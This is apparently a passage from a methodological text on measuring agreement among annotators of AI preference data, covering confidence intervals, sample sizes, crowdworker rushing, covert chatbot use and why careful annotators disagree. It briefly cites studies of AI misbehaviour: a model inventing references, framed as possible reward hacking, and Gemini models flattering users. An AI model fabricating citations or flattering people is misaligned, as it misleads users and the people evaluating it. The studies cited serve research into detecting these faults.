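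| *ReFigBench*, between people | 91 of 154 | 59% | 51% to 67% |

The two authors had a kappa of 0.818, which they described as "substantial" to "almost perfect". Given how evenly balanced their answers were, the interval for raw agreement corresponds to a kappa between about 0.44 and 0.95.

### Why 82%, 81% and 78% cannot be ranked

The Wilson intervals for LIMA's crowd–crowd score of 82% and author–author score of 78% largely overlap. This doesn't rule out a real difference, because the scores come from the same 50 items, and comparing them item by item can detect smaller differences than comparing their intervals.

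Suppose each of the 50 items supplied one pair of crowd labels and one pair of author labels. The crowd then scored 41 points and the authors 39. The strongest evidence for a real difference would be four items on which the crowd pair scored half a point more, with identical scores on the other 46. If the two groups were equally consistent, each of those four differences would be equally likely to favor either group, and all four would favor the same group one time in eight. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce it at most one time in twenty. So no arrangement of the labels could make 82% significantly higher than 78%, and the gap between 82% and the crowd–author score of 81% is even weaker evidence of a difference.

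*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared eight rules for combining model judges' verdicts against clinicians' labels on a sample of the same size, 50 items. The intervals for kappa overlapped heavily, so the paper appropriately described the result as a pattern in the estimates rather than an established ranking.

### Half points and the bootstrap

The Wilson formula assumes that each item is either a match or not. Tie-discounted accuracy also has half points, which make the formula's margin too wide. The bootstrap handles them by imitating the act of drawing another sample:

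1. Write down the score for each of the 50 items: 1, ½ or 0.
2. Draw 50 scores at random from this list, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average of the 50 drawn scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the averages. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

Readers need the item scores to work out the bootstrap interval for LIMA's 82%, because two different patterns of scores could produce that average. The interval is roughly 70% to 92% if there were 41 matches and nine opposite winners, but narrows to roughly 75% to 89% if there were 32 matches and 18 half points.

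The same method works for kappa, alpha or the difference between two scores. To compare crowd–crowd agreement with author–author agreement, researchers should draw samples of whole items, keep both scores for each item, and calculate the difference in each sample. Omar and colleagues do this in their test of model judges, so a sample of unusually easy items raises alpha both with and without the model's labels.

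### How many items to check

Near a given agreement rate *p*, a margin of *m* requires about

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

At 80% agreement, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 62 items (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, rounded up). A margin of five points requires 246, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. Researchers who don't know what rate to expect can assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, and check 97 items for a ten-point margin or 385 for a five-point margin.

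The size of the full dataset hardly affects these numbers. A five-point margin requires 198 items from a dataset of 1,000, 240 from 10,000, and 246 from a million. Each randomly drawn item is equally informative about the overall rate, whatever the dataset's size. The size matters only when researchers check a large part of the dataset, because they then already know most of the answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 comparisons, about 3% of their total, and their interval would have been almost the same width if those 50 had been 0.003%.

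A statement such as "we checked 3% of the data" is therefore poor evidence of quality. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey led by Klie, found that dataset papers often fail to report properly who annotated the data, how the work was planned and how quality was checked. Klie and colleagues later found only a few papers that reported an error rate. None of these gave an interval for it, and none that had inspected only part of its data justified its sample size.

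A sample of 100 items gives only a rough estimate of how often rare errors occur. If the true error rate in a batch of 1,000 labels is 5%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, almost as large as the rate. A sample of 200 reduces the margin to 2.75 points.

A small sample can contain no errors even when the full dataset contains many. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 items is (1 − *e*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *e* is about 5.8%, so a sample of 50 with no errors gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on the error rate. In a dataset of 40,000 labels, an error rate of 5.8% would mean more than 2,300 wrong labels. Lowering the bound to 1% would require a sample of 299 with no errors.

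### The chance of noticing a problem

A check also needs enough items to detect the problem it is meant to find. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when one exists, and researchers often aim for at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two dialogue systems where 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time.

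Significant results from small studies also exaggerate the size of the effect. With 25 people, a result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose B, so every such result overstates the true 65%.

The same calculation applies to an author check. Suppose Mei and Jonas, the two imagined researchers, would accept 80% agreement between workers and authors but would rewrite the instructions if it were 70%. If the true rate is 70%, a check of 50 items has only about a 32% chance of finding agreement significantly below 80%. They would need nearly 140 items to raise that chance to 80%. Telling 82% from 78% in two separate samples would take about 1,570 items in each, more than all 1,500 comparisons in the LIMA study.

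Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons of rated text from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% had three raters per item. They then simulated experiments, using several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary. With 100 items and three raters, a typical experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost a whole point on a five-point scale. These were ratings of single texts, so the figures don't carry over directly to pairwise choices, but the advice to simulate an experiment before paying for it still applies. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for reporting such experiments, includes a question about statistical power.

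### When a few workers supply most of the labels

The calculations so far assume that each item provides independent evidence. This assumption fails when the same worker judges several items, since a worker who misread the instructions will probably get several of them wrong. The problem is common in crowdsourcing, where a few prolific workers often do most of the work.

Suppose Mei checks ten labels from each of five workers. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

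design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of items per worker and ρ is the within-worker correlation, which measures how much more alike two results from one worker are than two from different workers. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 50 items carry as much information as 50/1.9, or about 26, independent ones. The interval around 82% widens from 69–90% to about 64–92%.

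When average agreement is 80%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that individual workers' true agreement rates typically differ from the average by about 13 points. A group with one careless worker and one very careful one could easily vary that much.

Checking more labels from the same five people adds little information. With 100 from each, the 500 labels are worth about 46 independent ones, and no number of extra labels from these people could raise this above 50. A sample of 50 labels from 50 different workers is already worth 50. A sample is worth less when workers contribute unevenly. If one worker supplied 30 of the 50 labels and 20 others supplied one each, the sample would be worth only about 18.

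The bootstrap can allow for this if researchers resample workers instead of single items and keep each worker's labels together. With five workers, however, only 126 different combinations are possible, so the interval is unreliable. Prompts and source materials can create the same dependence. *ReFigBench* resampled the original figures because several comparisons could come from one figure. Its interval for agreement between the automated judge and people was 70.7% to 74.1%.

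### More items or more annotators per item

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring who gave each label. They used three datasets that record annotators' identities. In one, 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In another, 17,280 people judged the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people labelling every comment in a batch.

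The researchers simulated two models. The first gave answers resampled from the human labels. The second did the same, but with 30% of its answers randomly altered, so the first was better by design. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of human labels needed to show this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

They calculated this in two ways. One drew new annotators for every item, as if nobody had judged more than one. The other kept annotators together across the items or batches they had judged. The table gives results for two scores, one comparing the models' most common label with people's and the other comparing the whole spread of labels.

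| Dataset | Score | Labels needed, ignoring identity | Labels needed, keeping annotators together | Annotators per item in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Most common label | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Spread of labels | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Safety conversations | Most common label | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety conversations | Spread of labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

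On the toxic comments, ignoring identity made a study look adequate with as little as a fifth of the labels it needed. On the safety conversations, the number of labels needed did not change, but only because the researchers tested label totals in large steps. For the most common label, the probability of seeing such a gap by chance rose from 1.9% to 4.5%, which is barely significant.

Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset builders seriously consider collecting more labels per item. Their results support this for measuring the spread of opinion, but its value for other purposes is uncertain. For the first row, the best design was a single label on each of 2,500 comments. The last row implies 100 people judging just ten conversations. Ten may have been enough because the simulated fault affected all items equally. A real model might fail only on medical questions, which a sample of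 ten could easily miss.

A rough formula for a balanced study explains the trade. If *N* items receive *K* labels each from *W* workers in total, then

variance of the average score ≈ *V*(items)/*N* + *V*(workers)/*W* + *V*(rest)/(*N* × *K*)

The three *V*s measure how much scores vary between items, between workers, and for all other reasons. With a fixed budget of *N* × *K* labels, the last term stays the same. More items shrink the first term, and more workers shrink the second. Researchers can hire more workers without collecting more labels per item, so for a win rate, one label on each of many items is usually still the best use of money, as long as the items are divided among many workers.

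### Wrong decisions from a thin overlap

A study with many labels may have few that researchers can use to measure agreement. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, had 236 annotations from five people, but one pair of annotators shared only 18 items. One of the two gave the same answer on all 18, so kappa was undefined for that pair. The author also withdrew a kappa of 0.71 that an earlier version had given as evidence that the question was well defined. The revised average kappa was 0.58 across the other nine pairs for whether a response was flattering, and 0.21 across all ten pairs for how flattering it was.

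Researchers with 5% overlap between pairs of human annotators could make the wrong decision about deploying a model judge 25% of the time, according to SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper with the same title. When picking the best of ten judges, they could be wrong 65% of the time. Picking at random would be wrong 90% of the time, so the labels helped, but not enough to rely on.

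The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline cases, but it does not give the size of the datasets, so the figure is hard to apply elsewhere. For example, 5% of 1,000 items is 50, while 5% of 40,000 is 2,000, which is enough to estimate an agreement rate near 80% to within two points.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were enough to decide whether a model could replace a human annotator, both in their simulations and for many of the real judges that passed their test with 300 items. At three human labels per item, 100 items require 300 labels. This question is easier to answer than which of ten judges is best, because a judge only has to avoid increasing disagreement by more than a set amount.

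### Choosing which items to check

A simple random sample needs no weighting, but it may contain very few items of a rare kind. Suppose Mei and Jonas suspect that workers struggle with health comparisons, which make up 200 of their 1,000. A random sample of 100 would contain about 20 of them.

In a stratified sample, researchers divide the items into groups and draw from each. Mei and Jonas could check 50 health comparisons and 50 others. Suppose workers match them on 60% of the health items and 90% of the rest. Health makes up only 20% of all comparisons, so the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, rather than the plain average of 75%. The margin on the overall rate is about seven points, the same as for a random sample of 100, but the margin on the health items falls from about 21 points to 14.

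Forgetting the weights can seriously distort results. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images chosen evenly across a model judge's scores. Without reweighting, the estimate of the judge's bias on one version of the system was off by more than 0.38, while the annotators' average scores were only around 1.

Very large weights are also risky. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a model searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, and the researchers mostly checked reports that the model had classified with low confidence. They also drew 100 reports that it had classified with very high confidence. If they had drawn only 15, each would have represented more than 300 others, and a single mistake by a reader could have dominated the estimated error rate.

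Stratifying can also reveal a failure that a good average hides. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model judge to help identify invented references. The full system agreed with people 96% of the time on a first check, but a judge that called every reference real might have done as well. The researchers then checked 150 references from four groups. In the group that an earlier program had accepted and the judge had never examined, only 12 of 20 labels were correct. The interval was wide, at 39% to 78%, but even 78% was low enough that the researchers had the judge re-examine the labels.

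Acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, tests whether a batch is good enough without estimating its error rate. In one plan from Klie and colleagues, researchers inspect 428 labels from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch if they find no more than eight errors. This plan accepts at least 99% of batches with a 1% error rate and at most 10% of batches with a 3% error rate. Checking only 50 labels and rejecting the batch after a single error would take much less work, but it would reject about 40% of batches with a 1% error rate.

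Sequential sampling saves effort by inspecting labels one at a time and stopping once the answer is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two datasets with known errors, using the same limits of 1% and 3%.

| Method | Named entities in news, 6.4% errors | Film reviews, 2.0% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval with a one-point margin | 803 to 1,389 | 992 to 1,993 |
| Acceptance sampling with one fixed sample | 585 | 682 |
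| Sequential sampling with an upper limit | 92 on average | 462 on average |

The first dataset was clearly bad, so about 92 labels were enough to reject it. The second fell between the two limits, so the decision took longer and varied from one simulation to the next.

Acceptance sampling requires a definition of an error, and preference labels usually don't have one. Mei could count a label as an error only when the worker broke an explicit rule, such as a rule against choosing a response that contains a plain falsehood. A contractor's batch could then pass or fail based on those errors, and Mei and Jonas could use a random sample to estimate agreement on the other labels.

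## How the conditions of crowd work lower agreement

Two crowdworkers can disagree about a pair of responses even if they share the same preferences, because one of them may have skimmed the text or let a chatbot answer. How often this happens depends partly on how researchers recruit, pay and instruct workers.

The most detailed evidence comes from ratings of single stories. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) first surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate text such as stories and puns. Most did not report workers' qualifications or pay. The researchers then ran the most common kind of evaluation themselves.

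"The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation" compared ratings of stories written by people and by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Both sets of stories answered the same 200 prompts from a Reddit fiction forum, where users had written the human stories, and every story was cut to 150 words or fewer. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, usually for $0.20 a story. Each experiment used new workers. Three English teachers also rated 200 human stories and 200 GPT-2 stories through the same interface.

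### The same task on three days

Karpinska and colleagues ran the task with human stories on three different weekdays, starting at the same time each day. Workers needed an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and had to be in an English-speaking country. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Who rated what | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
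|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories beside human ones | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Teachers, human stories | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
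| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.07 |

The stories, instructions and filters were identical on all three days, but alpha for grammar was 0.21 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.18 on the third. A study run only on the second day would have found almost no agreement beyond chance on any criterion.

The filters on workers' accounts did little to raise agreement. Alpha for grammar was 0.08 with no filters, 0.07 with a required approval rate of 90%, and 0.05 with the minimum of 1,000 tasks added. Adding the location filter as well gave 0.21 on day 1, but the same filters gave −0.03 on day 2. A separate run with workers outside English-speaking countries is better evidence for the location filter, because their alpha was 0.03 or lower on every criterion. However, some workers hide their location, so the filter does not exclude everyone it is meant to.

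Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of at least 98%, so requiring a 90% approval rate excludes very few people.

### Reading a story in 13 seconds

Mechanical Turk recorded how long each task stayed open, but workers could open several tasks in different tabs and do them one after another, so the recorded times were too long. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. For one worker, the platform's average was 360 seconds per story, while the real average was 22 seconds and the median was 13. Reading 150 words at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute takes nearly 40 seconds, before any time for rating.

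When the researchers removed every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Stricter account filters barely helped, since the time limit still removed 35% of the ratings from workers with a 99% approval rate and at least 10,000 approved tasks.

On day 2, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, so rushed ratings had made the stories look worse. Too few ratings remained to recalculate alpha, so we don't know how much of the disagreement came from rushing.

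Most workers rated only one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half. The workers who kept several tasks open were often among those who rated the most stories. If two or three careless people did much of the work on day 2, that alone could explain the lack of agreement.

Workers earned $0.20 a story, so those who worked faster earned more per hour. A worker who spent 87 seconds on each story, the teachers' average for GPT-2 stories, would earn about $8 an hour, while one who spent 13 seconds would earn about $55. The researchers had aimed for at least $14 an hour, assuming that each story would take 50 to 55 seconds.

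Rushing could substantially lower agreement in pairwise comparisons. Suppose careful workers agree on 80% of items, which is a kappa of 0.6 when the two answers are equally common. If rushed workers answer at random and supply 42% of the labels, both labels on an item come from careful workers only 0.58², or 34%, of the time. On the other items, the labels match half the time. Overall agreement falls to 60% and kappa to 0.20, although careful workers still agree with each other on 80% of items.

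### Calibration

Even workers who read carefully have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means. Matching these numbers to levels of quality is called calibration. One worker might give a muddled story a 2 and a clear one a 4, while another gives them a 3 and a 5. They agree about which story is better, but they rate both stories differently.

Calibration can also depend on what a worker has seen. Karpinska and colleagues suspected that people who read only incoherent stories would rate more generously, so they had one group rate only GPT-2's stories and another rate each GPT-2 story beside the human story for the same prompt. The table shows how much higher the human stories scored on average.

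| How people saw the stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, separately (range over three days) | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Workers, side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, separately | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story, human or GPT-2, did not consistently rate the human stories higher. Workers who saw both kinds side by side rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. This supports the calibration explanation, although the two setups used different workers, and results varied a lot between groups of workers.

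The teachers could tell GPT-2's stories from the human ones without seeing them side by side. They had rated all 200 human stories a week before rating GPT-2's, so they had a basis for comparison. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most workers never rated that many.

Showing the stories side by side did not increase agreement between individual workers. Their alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when they saw those stories alone. The averages still improved, because averaging 600 ratings removes much of the random error. Alpha here measures agreement on the rating of each story, not on which story was better. Two workers who both preferred the human story could have given GPT-2's story different ratings.

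### Where the teachers agreed

On human stories, the teachers' alphas were almost the same as the workers' on days 1 and 3. Yet all three teachers gave the same grammar rating to 35.5% of the human stories, while all three workers did so for only 15.5% on day 1. Alpha understates the teachers' agreement because they gave mostly high ratings, and the kappa paradox affects alpha too. On the grammar of GPT-2's stories, the teachers' alpha was zero, although all three gave the same rating to nearly a quarter of the stories.

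The teachers' agreement exceeded the workers' by the most on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, with an alpha of 0.54 compared with 0.10. GPT-2 often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences, which is easy to notice when reading both the prompt and the story. The teachers' 0.54 may be partly due to chance, since alpha on this question was only 0.25 when Karpinska and colleagues repeated the study with three teachers from the freelance platform Upwork, though it was 0.49 for the relevance of human stories.

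The teachers agreed no better than chance on likability. They were paid, experienced and reading at a normal pace, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. More careful reading can raise agreement on whether a story follows its prompt, but maybe not on whether it is enjoyable.

Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 cases where they had disagreed most. Likability was left out as too subjective. They first rated each story again without seeing their old ratings, and in about 20% of cases the disagreement disappeared, apparently because one of them had made a mistake. Some other disagreements arose because one teacher lacked background knowledge that the story relied on, or because one marked down slang that the other thought suited the prompt.

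After discussion, the two teachers agreed on about 80% of the stories. They disagreed on the rest because one was stricter than the other. A written rule could have settled the question about slang in advance. Strictness would matter less in a pairwise comparison, because a strict reader is strict about both responses.

### Which findings apply to pairwise comparisons

The problems with weak account filters, prolific workers and rushing do not depend on the five-point scale, so they should also affect pairwise comparisons. Workers may be even more tempted to rush these comparisons, because they can choose A or B in a second without taking the two and a half minutes or so needed to read two 300-word responses.

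The alphas do not apply to pairwise comparisons. They are partly a result of some raters being stricter than others and of most stories scoring near the top of the scale, and a pairwise choice largely avoids both problems. GPT-2's stories were also much worse than the human ones, whereas researchers today often compare two fluent responses of similar quality.

### Training workers to recognise machine text

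Annotators sometimes disagree because they can't detect what they are asked to judge. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to read five passages each from stories, news articles or recipes and decide whether a person or a machine had written each one. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

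Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written text came from GPT-2. With GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, they were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, and alpha was between 0.00 and 0.05. They still answered "definitely" rather than "possibly" about half the time.

Carelessness can't be the only cause, because the researchers had already excluded 445 people, or 18.6% of participants across their experiments, for giving explanations that were vague, copied from the task or inconsistent with their answers. Many of the remaining workers relied on signs that didn't help. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the comments were about form, such as spelling and tone, and only 25% were about content. Workers also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were evidence of a human author or a machine.

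Clark and colleagues then tested three kinds of short training with new workers. The first consisted of written advice to look for repetition and factual errors instead of grammar. The second used three practice passages with the correct answers explained, and the third used pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-3.

| Training | Accuracy | Alpha, across the three kinds of text |
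|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Written advice | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Practice passages | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the practice passages produced a significant overall improvement, and it was small. But they changed what people paid attention to, since the share of comments about content doubled to 50%. Alpha was highest, at 0.11, for stories judged after written advice, but those workers were right only half the time. The advice may have led them to use the same unhelpful signs.

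Choosing the better response is a different task from spotting a machine author, and people may find it easier, but they can make the same mistake in both. Workers who judge two well-written responses by tone and layout will miss a false claim in one of them. Clark and colleagues recommend training workers with examples and asking them why they chose each answer, to check whether their criteria match the researchers'.

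### Low pay and short deadlines

Many Mechanical Turk workers earned far less than those in these studies. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a browser plugin to record the time 100 workers spent on 40,903 tasks. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 counting time spent on unpaid work such as looking for tasks and messaging requesters. Kauffman, who joined the platform in 2015 after a life-altering illness, rejects the idea that workers freely chose low pay and describes having "no meaningful choice".

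*Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Mechanical Turk had stopped accepting new users by early July 2026. The platform has since closed, so nobody can repeat these experiments there, but similar pressures exist elsewhere.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the advocacy group TechEquity, describes working conditions for people in the United States who train and test AI systems, often through contractors. The researchers surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem, and 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Their median wage was $15 an hour, but only 30% said they were paid for time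 when no tasks were available.

The union campaigns for these workers, so it has an interest in the findings, and the survey did not measure the quality of the workers' labels. Short deadlines and poor training could still plausibly lower agreement. Workers who don't know the standard have to make up their own, and their standards may differ.

### When annotators ask an AI

Crowdworkers can now save time by asking a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text. The estimate is old and comes from a writing task that chatbots do well, and Veselovsky and colleagues warned that it might not apply to other kinds of work.

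Some of the contractors who train OpenAI's models have also used AI to do their work. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, whose tasks include rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

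The article gives no rate for this, but it does show how hard it is to detect. The internal rules bar reviewers from using AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and from telling workers what raised suspicion. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and work that someone finished very quickly. Most of these signs appear only in writing, so if an annotator only chooses A or B, reviewers can inspect only the time taken and the pattern of answers.

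Workers who secretly use AI can raise agreement. Suppose careful workers agree with each other, and with a chatbot, on 65% of items. Suppose also that when two workers ask the chatbot about the same item, it gives them the same answer 95% of the time. If 40% of workers use it, both labels on an item come from the chatbot 16% of the time, and overall agreement rises from 65% to 70%. If 80% use it, agreement rises to 84%.

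The labels would then look more reliable, but many of them would no longer record what people prefer. A chatbot may also have biases, such as the preference for its own responses that Dettmers and colleagues found in GPT-4. The problem is worse when researchers use the labels to test a model judge, because they may be comparing the judge with itself.

Comparing the workers' labels with the authors' own might not reveal this. In the example where 40% of workers use the chatbot, workers would agree with each other only five percentage points more often than with the authors, and 50 items are too few to detect that gap reliably.

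A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had either chosen responses at random or deliberately chosen the worst one. Deliberately choosing the worse response does about twice as much damage as choosing at random, because it cancels out a careful label, while a random label on average adds nothing to the better response's lead. But someone who always chooses the worse response is easier to find, because they will agree with other annotators less often than chance would predict.

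### A search for workers who agree

Researchers can try to find better workers before collecting labels. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested a two-step search on Mechanical Turk in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They started with 200 workers in the United States who had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks.

1. In the qualification task, workers received training and then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary was grammatical and whether it matched the article. The researchers compared the answers with their own. The last article also contained an instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, as a test of attention. Sixty-two people failed this test, and only 26 passed the qualification task overall.
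2. In the endurance task, these 26 could rate 40 summaries on how well they captured the most important information. Twelve finished.

The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers found. The researchers then invited them to do a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and eight completed it. For comparison, 276 other workers who met the same account requirements also did the task.

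| Workers | Number | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Account filters only | 276 | 0.080 |
| After a time check, with at least three tasks completed | 25 | Almost unchanged |
| After a statistical filter, lenient | About 53 | 0.380 |
| After a statistical filter, strict | About 21 | 0.754 |
| Two-step search | 8 | 0.534 |
| CloudResearch, a commercial recruitment service | 8 | 0.513 |

The two-step search clearly found people who agreed more. The statistical filter's results are harder to trust because the filter estimated each worker's competence from the same labels the researchers then used to measure agreement, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The strict version of the filter also left 12 of the 30 tasks with no labels.

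The time check helped much less than Karpinska and colleagues' results might suggest. It removed workers who had spent too little time to read the text, but people can leave a page open without reading it. Time checks can still catch individual cases. In the endurance task, one worker often submitted answers before a typical reader could have finished the article, and removing that worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

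There was no evidence that higher agreement reflected better judgement. On a random sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could have been strong in either direction. GPT-4's correlation with the experts was 0.83. Scores from the two-step search workers did correlate with those from the CloudResearch workers, so the two groups may have shared an understanding of the task that differed from the experts'. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee correct answers.

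### An easy test and better pay

*HREF* used a shorter test for pairwise comparisons. It recruited native English speakers through Prolific who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate above 99%. Fifty people each judged ten pairs of easily distinguishable responses. *HREF* required at least nine correct answers and hired 16 people at $16 an hour.

Although these annotators spent about 180 seconds on each item, their leave-one-out agreement was only 67.0%, compared with 48.2% for random choices. Agreement also varied with the type of request. It was 74.3% for reasoning about numbers and 73.8% for extracting information from a text, but only 62.6% for brainstorming and 59.5% for general questions without a source text.

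The same kind of people judged every category, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. The researchers suggest that people apply different standards to open-ended responses and give different weight to qualities such as tone and detail. But they did not collect labels from people who failed the test, so they could not measure how much the test helped.

Better pay is a plausible remedy, but these studies offer little direct evidence for it because none of them changed pay while keeping everything else the same. Karpinska and colleagues aimed for at least $14 an hour and still found widespread rushing. The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. If they had doubled the price to $0.40 a story, a worker who took 87 seconds per story would earn about $17 an hour and one who took 13 seconds would earn about $111, so workers would still earn far more by rushing. Paying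 for time would remove that incentive but would require some check that people were working. Karpinska and colleagues also recommend limiting how many items each worker can judge, which would reduce the damage one careless worker can do.

Low pay can also affect the tests researchers use to select workers. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their qualification task, which they report as $2 an hour. Some of the 62 people who failed the attention test may have been capable workers who put in as much effort as they thought the pay justified.

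Crowd ratings can lose their price advantage once researchers discard the rushed ones. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144, including fees, for three crowd ratings of each of 200 stories, or $0.24 a rating. If they had to discard 42% of the ratings, each one they kept would cost about $0.41. The teachers' ratings cost about $0.31 each, although those from the Upwork teachers cost $0.44.

### Selecting for similar people

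A test that selects people who agree may also select people who think alike. Suppose 60% of careful workers always prefer a detailed plan to a short reply, and 40% always prefer the reply. Two workers chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If researchers keep only workers who usually side with the majority, everyone left will prefer the plan. Agreement and the plan's vote share both rise to 100%, and the data no longer include the preference of the other 40%.

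The risk depends on what the test measures. In *HREF*, one response in each test pair was supposed to be plainly better, so people with different tastes could all pass. Zhang and colleagues included a question about whether a summary captured the most important information, a criterion they call the most subjective of their six. A careful reader who disagreed about what was important could have lost marks. Their endurance task was less likely to select for taste, because workers only had to finish it.

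Other requirements can narrow the group before anyone takes a test. *HREF* accepted only native English speakers with degrees from the United States, Britain or Canada. These annotators may understand the responses well but may want different things from a chatbot than other users do.

Neither study tested whether people who passed had different preferences from those who failed. Researchers could check this by adding a few unscored comparisons with no clearly better response. If the people who fail split about evenly between the two responses, they may be guessing. If they clearly favour one response and those who pass favour the other, the test is probably selecting people for their preferences as well as for how carefully they work.

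## Why careful annotators prefer different responses

Two annotators can read both responses carefully, follow the same instructions and still choose differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why in two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the response with the higher score as the one the annotator preferred.

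One analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 counted a pair of responses as divisive when annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

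The researchers read 100 divisive pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. The table shows how common each cause was. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Example of the choice | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
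| Format | A numbered list or headings, in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Two ways of pretending to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Answers to a number theory question, one naming the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |
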